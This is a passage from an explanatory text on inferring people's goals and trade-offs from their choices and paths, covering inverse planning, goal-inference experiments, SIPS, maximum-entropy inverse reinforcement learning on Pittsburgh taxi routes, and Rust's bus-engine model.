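A sceptic could object that a trajectory is just another one-shot choice, made from a larger menu. Tom picked one restaurant out of two, and the walker picked one route out of all the routes in town. Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations this way, giving each complete trajectory a softmax probability based on its total reward.

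In a town without surprises, the sceptic is right. Zimmermann and Frejinger explain the proof using the recursive logit, a model of route choice that Mogens Fosgerau and colleagues published in 2013. Let v(a | k) be the utility of moving from corner k to corner a, and let V(k) be the value of standing at k, with V = 0 at the destination. With α = 1, the model sets

V(k) = ln Σ exp(v(a | k) + V(a))

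P(a | k) = exp(v(a | k) + V(a) − V(k))

where the sum runs over all the corners she can go to next. To get the probability of a route, we multiply the probabilities of its steps. The value of each corner along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is

P(route) = exp(total utility of the route − V(start))

This is the softmax rule applied to complete routes.

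For example, suppose the long road splits after the noodle shop into two lanes, each three blocks from the cafe. The cafe-goer has three routes, worth 6, 4 and 4. If she chooses among whole routes, she takes each lane with probability e⁴ ÷ (e⁶ + 2e⁴) = 0.107. If she chooses step by step, the split is worth ln(2e⁷) = 7.69, so the long road is worth 4.69 from the first corner. She takes it with probability 0.213 and then picks each lane half the time, so the probability of each lane is again 0.107.

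The match depends on valuing the road ahead with this logarithm. A walker who instead used the average, as the expected utility formula for a Markov decision process does, would value the long road at 4 and take each lane with probability 0.06.

But even where the two descriptions match, the route is still more informative than the meal, so the sceptic's redescription doesn't remove the extra evidence. If the walker chose among routes, an observer who recorded only the meal knows only that the walker took one of the routes that end at the cafe.

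### When news arrives on the way

The equivalence no longer holds when a walker can learn something after setting out. Because she doesn't yet know what she'll find, she can't choose a complete route at the start, only a policy, such as "take the long road, eat noodles if the shop is open, and if not, carry on to the cafe". The observer sees only how she acts in the situations that arise. As Yu and colleagues note, two drivers with different policies can make the same trip if the traffic never creates a situation in which they would act differently.

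Yu and colleagues show that when a person's choices are noisy, it can matter when the person decides. Some theorists still think a rational person can make every decision at the start. According to *Dynamic Choice and Timing-Independence* (Hey and Paradiso, 1999), the economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that people who judge their choices by the consequences can replace any sequence of choices with one choice of plan. His argument works for someone who never makes errors.

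In their example, a driver reaches a fork and learns whether traffic is heavy. Half the time it is, and the left road takes 3 units of time while the right road takes 2. Otherwise both roads take 2. Each unit lowers her utility by 1. If she decides at the fork, she goes left in heavy traffic with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e) = 0.27. If she picks a policy before leaving, the policies of going left in heavy traffic have an expected journey time of 3.5 units and the others 3, so she goes left in heavy traffic with probability e^−3.5 ÷ (e^−3.5 + e^−3) = 0.38.

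The mistake is more common in the second case because it looks smaller in advance. Before leaving, the driver sees a 50% chance of losing one unit of time, so she counts it as half a unit. At the fork she faces the full unit. An observer who is wrong about when she decides will misjudge her preferences. Suppose drivers go left in heavy traffic 27% of the time. An observer who thinks they decide at the fork will infer that they give each unit of time a weight of 1, while one who thinks they follow a plan will infer a weight of 2. Yu and colleagues had no traffic data to test which model fits real drivers better.

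If a model gives each complete history a probability based on its total utility, including the parts that the agent didn't control, it wrongly treats good luck as something she chose. The noodle-seeker would rather find the shop open, but she chooses only the road. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) recommends a method that conditions each action only on what the agent had seen by then. The two methods give the same answer when nothing is left to chance.

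Experiments suggest that people sometimes treat a plan and a series of decisions differently. Hey and Paradiso asked 40 students to bid for the right to play several gambles. One gamble paid nothing 70% of the time. Otherwise the player could take £4 or an 80% chance of £12. When students could choose after getting past the first stage, they bid £4.51 on average. When they had to choose beforehand, they bid an average of £2.42, although the possible prizes and their chances were the same. They bid an average of £3.92 when the same gamble was presented as a single choice between two lotteries, which wasn't significantly different from £4.51. Two other gambles gave the same pattern.

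The bids should be read with some caution. The better option in this gamble pays £2.88 on average, so a typical bid of £4.51 suggests that some students enjoyed gambling or misunderstood the auction. The bids also measure how much students liked each version, and the students might still have made the same choices in every version. *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect* (Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden, 1998) tested choices directly, with real money, and also found that the timing of a decision made a difference.

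In two-player games, it often makes no difference whether experimenters ask the second player to state in advance how she would answer every possible move or let her wait and answer the move actually made. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, found 29 comparisons of the two procedures, and 16 showed no difference. A model in which people choose a whole plan may therefore be good enough in many settings. Chen and Schonger, in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, offer a reason for the exceptions. The two procedures are equivalent in terms of money, but people may care about other things, and a player's decision for one situation can affect how she feels about another.

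### Would many separate choices do as well?

With enough separate choices, an observer might not need routes. The bets offered to Tom showed that a well-designed set of one-shot choices can separate belief from utility, and two questions would help a lot with our walker. The observer could ask whether she would bet on the noodle shop being open, and whether she would walk two extra blocks if there were nothing to see or eat on the way. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to machines by having a teacher select examples from several environments, because each can rule out reward functions that the others leave open.

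So records of where the walker eats can make up for not seeing the route only if they come from varied situations. If the observer records only where the walker eats, a hundred lunches at the cafe leave her at one third for each explanation, just as one lunch did, because the noodle shop has closed and the walker would eat at the cafe every day under all three explanations.

Even a list of informative choices is less informative without their order. Suppose the observer knows that the walker took each road once in two days but not which came first, and that the noodle-seeker can learn of the closure only by walking past the shop. The order makes no difference to the probability for the cafe-goer and the stroller, but it does for the noodle-seeker. She takes the long road and then the direct one with probability 0.993 × 0.881 = 0.875. If she went directly on the first day, she would still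 think the shop was open, so the reverse order has a probability of only 0.007 × 0.993 = 0.007. From equal priors, the posteriors are as follows.

| What the observer knows | Cafe-goer | Noodle-seeker | Stroller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long road, then direct | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Direct road, then long | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| One of each, order unknown | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.26 |

The same two choices are evidence that the walker wants noodles if she makes them in one order, but nearly rule that out if she makes them in the other. News usually changes what a person believes but not what she likes, so an observer who knows when it arrived can compare her choices before and after. Here the walker got the news by taking the long road, so her first choice also determined what she knew when she made the second.

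Counting choices can also mislead an observer when the person choosing gives in to temptation. Evans and colleagues showed 50 people three separate walks by the same person, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. On the trip to the cafe, he took a long detour that avoids the second donut shop. A tally of meals would suggest that he prefers donuts, and a model that made no allowance for temptation gave the same result. A model that did allow for it gave a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the cafe, and 54% of the people thought so too. That is too close to half to show that most people would interpret the walks this way, but about half of these people did, even though he ate donuts twice as often.

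## Inferring a goal from part of a path

An observer often wants to infer the walker's goal before she reaches it. For example, a friend trying to catch up with her has to guess where she is heading from the few streets she has covered so far. He can do this with inverse planning, by applying Bayes' rule after each step.

Inverse planning usually deals with *goals*, a simple kind of preference in which the agent wants to reach one place and every step before she gets there carries a penalty. The observer lists the goals she might have. For each goal, he values every action at minus the total penalty for that action and for the best route to the goal from where the action takes her. As with any other explanation of a walk, he then turns the values into softmax probabilities, multiplies each goal's prior by the probabilities of the steps so far, and divides the results by their sum.

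Suppose the high street has three corners and ends at the third. A side street leads off each corner to a back lane, which runs parallel to the high street. The noodle shop is at the far end of the first side street, the donut shop at the far end of the second, and the cafe at the far end of the third. Every block costs 1, α is 1, and the walker starts at the first corner. At the first two corners she either turns into the side street or carries on. At the third she turns or goes back.

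From the first corner, the noodle shop is one block away if she turns and three blocks away if she carries on, by way of the second side street and the lane. The difference is 2, so if she wants noodles she carries on with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e²) = 0.12. If she wants donuts or the cafe, both ways are equally short, so she carries on half the time. The table starts from equal priors and lists noodles, donuts and the cafe in that order.

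| Her move | Probability of the move under each goal | Probability of each goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the first side street | 0.12, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.11, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Passes the second side street | 0.12, 0.12, 0.50 | 0.04, 0.18, 0.77 |
| Turns back at the end | 0.50, 0.50, 0.12 | 0.11, 0.45, 0.45 |

The probability that she wants donuts rises when she passes the noodle shop's street, falls when she passes the donut shop's street, and rises again when she turns back. The last row is the same as the first. She made a mistake by passing the donut shop's street if she wants donuts, or an equally large one by turning back if she wants the cafe, so the observer can't tell which she wants. Most people, though, would probably have ruled out the cafe.

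### Changes of mind and errands

Someone who saw her turn back might think that she had changed her mind, or that she had gone to the end of the street to post a letter. The calculation above allows for neither possibility. Baker and colleagues (2009) built a model of each and compared both with the *fixed-goal model*, which works like the table.

In the *changing-goal model*, the agent may take up a new goal after any step. In the *subgoal model*, she keeps one final goal but may have to visit another place first. The researchers also tested a rule of thumb, the *latest-step rule*, based only on the agent's latest step. It is the changing-goal model with the chance of a change set to 1, because earlier steps then provide no evidence about the current goal.

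Suppose that after each step, the walker in our town has a 25% chance of choosing again from the three goals. After she turns back, the models give these probabilities.

| Model | Noodles | Donuts | Cafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Changing goal | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Latest step only | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The latest-step rule does not use her earlier step past the noodle shop's street. The changing-goal model uses that step but gives it less weight, and it makes donuts the best guess.

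### The maze experiments

Baker and colleagues tested the models on three groups of volunteers at MIT. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 displays of a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The researchers told them that each dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals. Goal A was in the top right corner, B was in the bottom right, and C's position changed from one display to the next. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation stopped partway, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was.

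The viewers' ratings depended on what else the alien could have done. When the wall was solid, an alien going round it could have been heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap, an alien heading for B would have gone through it, so the viewers gave B a lower rating if the alien went round.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the same paths up to a later point, then judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier moment. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete trips by one alien to a single marked goal. After each trip, they judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. One route was direct, and the other went through a spot where some of the aliens had changed direction on earlier trips.

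The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average ratings, on displays held out from the fitting.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment the latest-step rule did almost as well as the changing-goal model, because the two make nearly the same prediction on most displays. They differ when an alien has gone round a wall with a gap and its latest steps lead equally towards A and B. Viewers rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the latest-step rule made the two about equally likely, so the viewers were still using the earlier part of the path. If the next step led clearly towards B, the viewers switched to B, while the fixed-goal model still favoured A.

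The second experiment distinguished the models more clearly. The fixed-goal and subgoal models have to give one answer for the whole path, so they can't represent a viewer who thinks the alien wanted A at first and B later.

The third experiment tested how people interpret detours. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route, so its predictions were unrelated to what people expected. The changing-goal model treats a detour as a change of goal and predicts more changes at unpredictable moments. Only the subgoal model predicts that an alien will detour to the same spot again.

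People inferred a subgoal when the aliens took indirect paths, and were more confident when the detour was longer. They also grew more confident when trips from different starting points went through the same spot. They didn't infer a subgoal when an alien only went around a wall, because the wall explained the bend.

We can use the same reasoning for the walker's trip up the high street and back. Suppose the observer considers whether she only wants donuts or wants to post a letter at the end of the street first. With a letter to post, she passes each side street with probability 0.88, and the whole walk has a probability of 0.39. Without a letter, the walk has a probability of 0.03, so it is 13 times as probable if she has one to post.

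That isn't enough to make the letter the better explanation, because an observer who considers an errand at one place has to consider errands at the others too. If he thinks there is a 10% chance of an errand, equally likely to be at any of six places, the prior for this one is only 1 in 60. No errand is still about four times as probable as the letter. But if she makes the same trip the next day, the letter becomes about three times as probable as no errand. The low prior keeps the observer from inferring an errand from every stray step, but he can still recognize a real one when the evidence repeats.

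One model best matched the viewers' ratings in the first two experiments, and another did in the third. Baker and colleagues checked whether the aliens' paths could explain this difference by calculating how probable each model made them, without using the ratings. In each experiment, the model that best explained the paths also best matched the viewers, so people may choose whichever kind of goal suits the behaviour they see. However, the researchers had designed the third set of paths to suggest subgoals, and had told everyone that the dots were intelligent beings. The experiments are good evidence that people can reason this way about simple mazes, but weaker evidence about what they do in a real street.

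Programs that track moving targets also work better when they allow for changes of goal. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) describes a method that allows the target's goal to switch at any time. Many earlier trackers assumed a single goal, which often fails when the target changes plans or tries to deceive the observer.

### Paths that fail

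All of these models assume that the agent can work out the best route and only sometimes fails to follow it. Real people often don't work it out. Suppose the walker is heading for the cafe and takes an alley that leads straight towards it but ends in a wall. If going in and out adds six blocks, then under the softmax rule with α = 1, a walker who could see the whole map would enter the alley about once in 400 trips. An observer who uses that rule might conclude that she didn't want to go to the cafe.

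Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, attribute an agent's mistakes to its planning instead of to its individual steps. They point out that even 18-month-olds will help an adult whose plan has failed, which requires guessing what the adult was trying to do. Their program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), models an agent that plans a little, acts, and plans again.

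The agent begins with a random *budget*, which is the number of situations it will examine before it moves. With the settings in the main tests, the budget averages 38. The agent then searches outwards from where it is and picks each situation s to examine with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

Here f(s) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough estimate of the cost from s to the goal, and γ controls how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its plan as far as the last situation it picked. It plans again when it gets there, or sooner if something unexpected happens.

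For the walker in the alley, the rough estimate could be the straight-line distance to the cafe. With a small budget, she doesn't examine the far end of the alley before she sets off, so the alley looks like a good route. Going in is then evidence *for* the cafe as her goal, and so is turning round at the wall. A false belief that the alley was open would also explain the walk, so the observer can't tell from this one trip whether she didn't know about the wall or didn't think that far ahead.

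The observer also has to consider all the plans that the agent might have formed, and there are too many to list. SIPS uses a sample of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. After each observation, it extends only the plans that have run out or no longer fit the situation, and it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted what happened. If a few guesses hold most of the weight, it replaces low-weight guesses with copies of high-weight ones. It can also bring back a goal that it dropped too early. The weights at any moment approximate the posterior. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning usually requires more computation at the start, because it needs a complete policy for every goal before it can evaluate the first step.

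The researchers tested SIPS on a maze game in which an agent wants one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens one door and then disappears. On one path, the agent picks up a key, sets off, and then goes back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue gem. When the agent turned back, both SIPS and people switched their guess to the blue gem. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning continued to give the yellow gem a high probability because, with softmax errors, undoing earlier steps is a fairly ordinary mistake. Our observer couldn't choose between donuts and the cafe for the same reason. On this path, the correlation with people's judgments was 0.99 for SIPS and 0.80 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning.

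On another path, the agent uses its key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, but this leaves it unable to ever reach the gem. Some methods of recognizing plans assume that the agent can always achieve its goal, so after this they can't infer that the agent wants the blue gem. SIPS could, because it models agents that sometimes make plans that lead to a dead end. Over ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed, SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's judgments, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. This was a pilot study with only eight people.

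Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also measured how often each program's top guess was right after three quarters of a path. The four tasks were driving a taxi passenger to a destination, playing the gem game, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word, and attacking computer servers. They ran two versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and gave one of them all the test paths in advance.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | The same, given the paths in advance |
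|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary version did no better than chance on the gems and the server attacks. Those tasks have about 10⁵ and 10³⁰ possible states, and it couldn't compute reliable values for them within its limit of 250,000 rounds of calculation. The low scores are therefore due more to the difficulty of the planning problem than to any fault in the softmax rule. The version with advance access to the paths identified the right goal more often than SIPS on every task, but it wouldn't work on a path still in progress.

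SIPS has a clearer advantage in speed. It averaged 0.86 seconds per step on the gem game, compared with 154 seconds for the ordinary version. The accuracy figures are somewhat biased towards SIPS, because the researchers generated the inefficient test paths with the planner that SIPS assumes. A fairer test used paths produced by five people. SIPS identified the right goal 79% of the time in the gem game and 73% in block words, so the method doesn't depend on knowing exactly how the agent plans.

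### Inferring how far someone looks ahead

SIPS doesn't estimate how much a particular agent plans. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer this together with what the agent wants. In their opening example, an agent goes to an orange star instead of a blue one, so it seems to prefer orange. In a second maze, the orange star is just as close but the way to it is harder to find, and the agent goes to the blue star.

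No fixed set of preferences would make a perfect planner do both. Softmax errors don't explain the difference either, because the orange star is worth as much as before and takes as much effort to reach. But an agent that looks only a few moves ahead would miss the orange star in the second maze. Likewise, a walker who likes noodles best might go to the cafe whenever the way to the noodle shop is complicated.

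The model averages over the possible budgets b:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b) × P(a | s, rewards, b)

It then searches for the rewards and the distribution of budgets that make the observed actions most probable. Planning from scratch for each budget would be slow, so Jacob and colleagues use planning methods that can stop at any time with a usable answer. A search 20 moves deep produces the answers for depths 1 to 19 along the way, so testing all 20 budgets takes about as long as testing the largest.

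They first tried this on routes through a maze with five exits, taken by five simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The model recovered these budgets almost exactly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The softmax model's noise setting came out about the same for all five agents, so it didn't capture the only difference between them. Since the agents planned exactly as the model assumes, this shows only that the method can recover budgets from agents that have them.

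For the chess test, the researchers trained their model on about 6 million moves from games between people, then inferred budgets from a set of about 75,000 moves that included the players' ratings and time limits. In chess, the budget is the number of positions the player considers before moving. When players were grouped by rating, the model correctly predicted 44.17% of moves. The best existing approach, which infers how much players trust their first instincts instead of how long they search, predicted 43.77%. A model that imitated players without any search predicted 42.06%.

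An improvement of 0.4 percentage points has little practical value. The inferred budgets are more interesting, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. We would expect all three if the model had measured how much people think ahead. However, the researchers assumed that everyone wanted to win, so the chess games don't show that the method can separate preferences from planning in people. In a third test, on how people describe colours to a partner, the model predicted no better than softmax overall.

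### Fixing one part to infer another

In the chess test, the researchers fixed the preference and inferred the planning. Inverse reinforcement learning usually fixes the planning and infers the preference. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) treat both as cases of one method. They start with a *planner*, a function that turns a situation and a set of parameters into behaviour. The parameters can include utilities, beliefs about how the world works, and any biases the investigator wants to study.

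The investigator fixes the *normative* parameters at the values she thinks the decision-maker ought to have. She then infers the *descriptive* parameters by finding the values that bring the planner's behaviour as close as possible to the observed trajectories, given the normative values. The *inverse decision model* is the planner's behaviour with both sets of values.

What the investigator fixes depends on her question. If she wants to know what a doctor is trying to achieve, she can assume the doctor plans well and infer the utilities. If she already knows what the doctor should be trying to achieve, she can fix the utilities and infer how the doctor falls short. She has to fix something, because otherwise too many combinations of aims and biases would fit the same behaviour.

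For example, Jarrett and colleagues built a planner with three possible limitations. *Flexibility* is how readily the agent departs from a default action to do what seems best. *Optimism* is how far its beliefs about the world lean towards favourable possibilities. *Adaptivity* is how easily it changes those beliefs in response to surprising evidence.

They first applied it to simulated doctors who decide whether a patient has a disease that half the patients have. Each test is right 70% of the time and lowers the doctor's payoff by 1. A correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36. After two positive tests, the probability of disease is 84%, and after three it is 93%. An unbiased doctor waits for the third test.

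Two biased doctors stop after the second test. One is too optimistic and overestimates how much each test shows. The other reads the tests correctly but is less adaptive and settles for less evidence, so their decisions look much the same. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which attributes all their decisions to utilities, estimated that the optimistic doctor considered a wrong diagnosis 2.7 times as bad as a correct one was good, and that the other doctor considered it 2.6 times as bad. The true ratio was 3.6 for both. An investigator using that method would think that both doctors cared too little about mistakes, and could not tell them apart. With the utilities fixed, the new model identified the two biases correctly from 1,000 simulated trajectories.

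Jarrett and colleagues then used records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Every six months, doctors decided whether to order a brain scan. The researchers set a penalty of 1 for each scan and a reward of 2.5 for becoming more than 90% sure of the patient's condition. They measured optimism on a scale where larger numbers are closer to neutral. The estimate was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for those with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. The doctors seemed less optimistic about the last three groups, which fits medical knowledge of who is at risk.

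Nobody checked these estimates against what the doctors believed. The estimates also depend on the payoffs the researchers chose. If the doctors thought a scan was more worthwhile for older patients, that could show up as a difference in optimism, because nothing else in the model could account for it. Jarrett and colleagues accept this and describe the results as an "as-if" interpretation of the doctors' behaviour. The simulation is stronger evidence for the method because the researchers knew the right answer, although they had generated the data from their own model.

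### Work in 2025 and 2026

The basic calculation has changed little since 2009, and *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) still uses it. Most of the new work removes restrictions on what the observer can infer.

SIPS chooses from a short list of goals, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues named as a limitation because people can have endlessly many goals. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a robot system that infers goals in the form of short computer programs. A program can specify several subgoals, their order, and constraints such as where an object has to go.

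*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) also removes the planner. A language model proposes programs that might have produced the behaviour, and Bayes' rule weights them by how well they predict each action. The programs can describe routines as well as plans, which could help explain a walker who takes the long road out of habit. A model that assumes planning would have to explain her route by something she wanted there. *AutoToM* (2025) instead automates the choice of which mental states, such as beliefs or goals, to include in the model. It proposes a model for each question and adjusts it as needed.

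Allowing a wider range of programs also brings back the problem of the invented errand, because for any path there is some program that reproduces it exactly, including its mistakes. The observer therefore needs a prior that favours simple programs, and when the path is short, that prior may determine the answer.

Another approach is to choose the setting instead of improving the model. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) presents a method for finding the environments in which an agent's actions would reveal most about how it thinks. In our town, an experimenter who wanted to know whether the walker prefers donuts or the cafe could start her on the back lane between the two shops, where her first step would already be good evidence, rather than at the first corner of the high street, where both goals make the same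 move equally likely.

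## Inferring trade-offs from many journeys

Two drivers can leave the same village for the same city, one paying a toll to use the motorway and the other taking a slower, free road. An observer who knows where they are going can't explain the difference unless she also knows how much each driver minds losing time and spending money.

We can describe what a traveller cares about on the way as a set of *weights* on the *features* of a route, such as travel time, tolls or dangerous junctions. To get the utility of a route, we multiply the total of each feature by its weight and add up the results. In the maze experiments, the researchers assumed a penalty for each step and inferred the goal, whereas here the observer knows the destination and infers the weights. One journey is rarely enough, but she can combine many journeys, even to different places, if the weights stay the same.

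### The value of an hour

Suppose a driver often chooses between a free road and a toll road that is 10 minutes shorter and €2 dearer. She takes the toll road 73% of the time. Let a be the utility she loses per minute and b the utility she loses per euro, so the toll road is better by 10a − 2b. Under the softmax rule with α = 1, the difference in utility between two options equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. The odds here are 0.73 ÷ 0.27 = 2.7, and the logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so

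10a − 2b = 1

On another trip, the toll road is only 5 minutes shorter and again €2 dearer. She takes it half the time, so the odds are 1, the logarithm is 0, and

5a − 2b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 5a = 1. So a is 0.2 per minute and b is 0.5 per euro. A minute is worth 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = €0.40 to her, and an hour is worth €24.

The 10-minute trip alone would not have been enough to work out what an hour is worth to the driver. If b were 0.1, a would have to be 0.12 and an hour would be worth €72, but if b were 2, a would have to be 0.5 and an hour would be worth €15. The observer could conclude only that an hour is worth more than €12, because the driver pays €2 to save 10 minutes more often than not.

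The 5-minute trip alone gives the value of time, since a driver who is evenly split must value 5 minutes at €2. But it doesn't show how consistently she follows her preferences. Weights of 2 per minute and 5 per euro would also produce an even split on that trip, but then she would almost always pay to save 10 minutes.

Two trips help only if time and money vary separately. If the other toll road had saved 20 minutes and cost €4 more, the second equation would have been 20a − 4b = 2, which is the first equation doubled.

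Once the observer has the weights, she can predict choices she has never seen. If the toll on the 10-minute trip rose to €5, the toll road would be worse by 0.5, and the driver would take it about 38% of the time.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Real road networks offer far more than two routes, and the routes differ in many features. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave each route the probability

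P(route) = exp(θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + …) / Z

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the route's feature totals, such as its miles of motorway and its number of left turns. The θs are the weights, which are negative for features that drivers dislike. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible routes, so the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax rule applied to whole routes, with α absorbed into the weights.

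The formula comes from a requirement about averages. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had proposed looking for behaviour with the same average feature totals as the person observed. If utility is a weighted sum of features, two sets of routes with the same average totals have the same average utility, whatever the weights are. But many different mixtures of routes can have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the greatest *entropy*, which spreads the probability as evenly as the averages allow, because they wanted to avoid attributing to drivers any preference that the feature totals didn't require. This mixture has exactly the form above.

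The toll-road driver illustrates this matching. Suppose she makes each of her two trips 100 times, and the free road always takes 30 minutes. On average she drives for 25.1 minutes and pays €1.23. A program starts with both weights at zero, which implies that she takes each road half the time and averages 26.25 minutes and €1. It adjusts each weight in proportion to the gap between the actual and predicted averages, recalculates the predictions, and repeats until the gaps close. This happens at weights of −0.2 and −0.5, the same as before. These weights also make her recorded choices as probable as possible.

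A real map has too many routes to list, so the program calculates Z by working backwards from the destination. At each junction, it stores the sum of the exponentials for all the routes from there to the destination. It then works forwards from the start to find how often drivers would use each road.

### Pittsburgh taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues used this method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The drivers covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, and the researchers divided the records into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then used a fifth of the rest to learn the weights and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The map had over 300,000 road segments. Each route had 22 feature totals, covering the type of road, its speed, its number of lanes and the turns between segments.

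For each test trip, the researchers gave several models the start and the destination and compared the predicted route with the real one.

| Model | Average share of the distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the distance predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax at each turning, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
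| Softmax at each turning, route with the lowest penalty | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning searches for weights that make the recorded routes better than any alternative by a clear margin, and it works badly when drivers are inconsistent. The maximum-entropy model gave a typical recorded route about three times the probability that the softmax model of individual turns did.

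Predicting that drivers would take the fastest route was correct for 72% of the distance. The learned weights added about six percentage points, a useful improvement for a navigation system. The researchers also combined the weights with Bayes' rule to guess a driver's destination from part of a trip.

The weights are harder to interpret as preferences. They describe the 25 drivers together, so they can't show that one driver avoids left turns and another doesn't mind them. The features didn't include tolls, so the researchers expressed the penalties in seconds instead of money. For example, each additional road segment, whatever its length, had a penalty of 1.4 seconds.

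A weight can also absorb the effect of something missing from the list of features. If drivers avoid a group of small streets because of potholes, the model may record a dislike of small streets. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of such methods, that weights which reproduce today's routes may not predict what drivers will do after a road closes or a toll is introduced. They found little evidence from real changes of that kind. The test on withheld trips doesn't address this problem, because those trips come from the same drivers and roads.

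### Whole routes and single turnings

A model of choices at each turning gives the same route probabilities as a model of one choice among whole routes only if the driver takes account of every route ahead, as in the recursive logit. In the taxi study's turning model, the driver considers only the best route ahead, so the probabilities can differ.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes from A to B. One route leaves A by its own road, and the other two share a road out of A before they split. Softmax over whole routes gives each route probability one third. In the turning model, the driver first compares the two roads out of A. The best route along each is equally good, so she takes each road half the time. She then divides the shared road's half equally between its two routes, so the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%. If all three routes enter B by separate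 roads, she would take each a third of the time when driving from B back to A.

The turning model can make a worse route the most probable one. Suppose the two routes that share a road are each a minute faster than the separate route, and each minute has a weight of −0.2. The driver then takes the shared road 55% of the time, but this is split evenly between its two routes, so she takes each of them only 27% of the time and the slower route 45% of the time.

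An observer who picks the wrong model will therefore infer the wrong weights. Suppose drivers do split 50%, 25% and 25%. She would conclude that the three routes are equally good if she used the turning model, but that the separate route is better by ln 2 = 0.69 if she used the whole-route model. That difference is worth about three and a half minutes to a driver who loses 0.2 per minute. She might then look for some attraction on that route to explain a preference that drivers don't have.

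The uneven split that Ziebart and colleagues treat as a fault of the turning model is sometimes the more sensible prediction. Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015), in *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, point out that when two of three equally good routes overlap, we would expect about half the travellers to go each way at the first fork. If the two overlapping routes differ only in the last street, most people would consider them one route with a small variation. The whole-route model did better on the taxi data, but only by one or two percentage points in the best comparison, so the result may not hold in a city where good routes overlap more.

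### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Economists were estimating trade-offs from sequences of decisions two decades before the taxi study. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. He had to weigh spending thousands of dollars on a replacement now against smaller expenses in the months ahead from an old engine, which cost more to run and was more likely to break down.

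The data were monthly odometer readings and replacement records for 104 buses over about ten years. Across the company's fleet, the mileage at replacement varied from about 82,000 to 387,000, so Zurcher clearly wasn't replacing engines at a fixed mileage. Rust gave the two options these values:

Keep: −c(x) + β × expected value of next month, at a higher mileage

Replace: −R − c(0) + β × expected value of next month, with a new engine

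Here x is the mileage since the last replacement, c(x) is the monthly running cost at that mileage, R is the cost of replacement, and β is how much Zurcher cares about next month relative to this month. The softmax rule turns the two values into probabilities. Rust attributed the randomness to things Zurcher knew that the records left out, rather than to error. Examples include a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly, or a shortage of workshop space.

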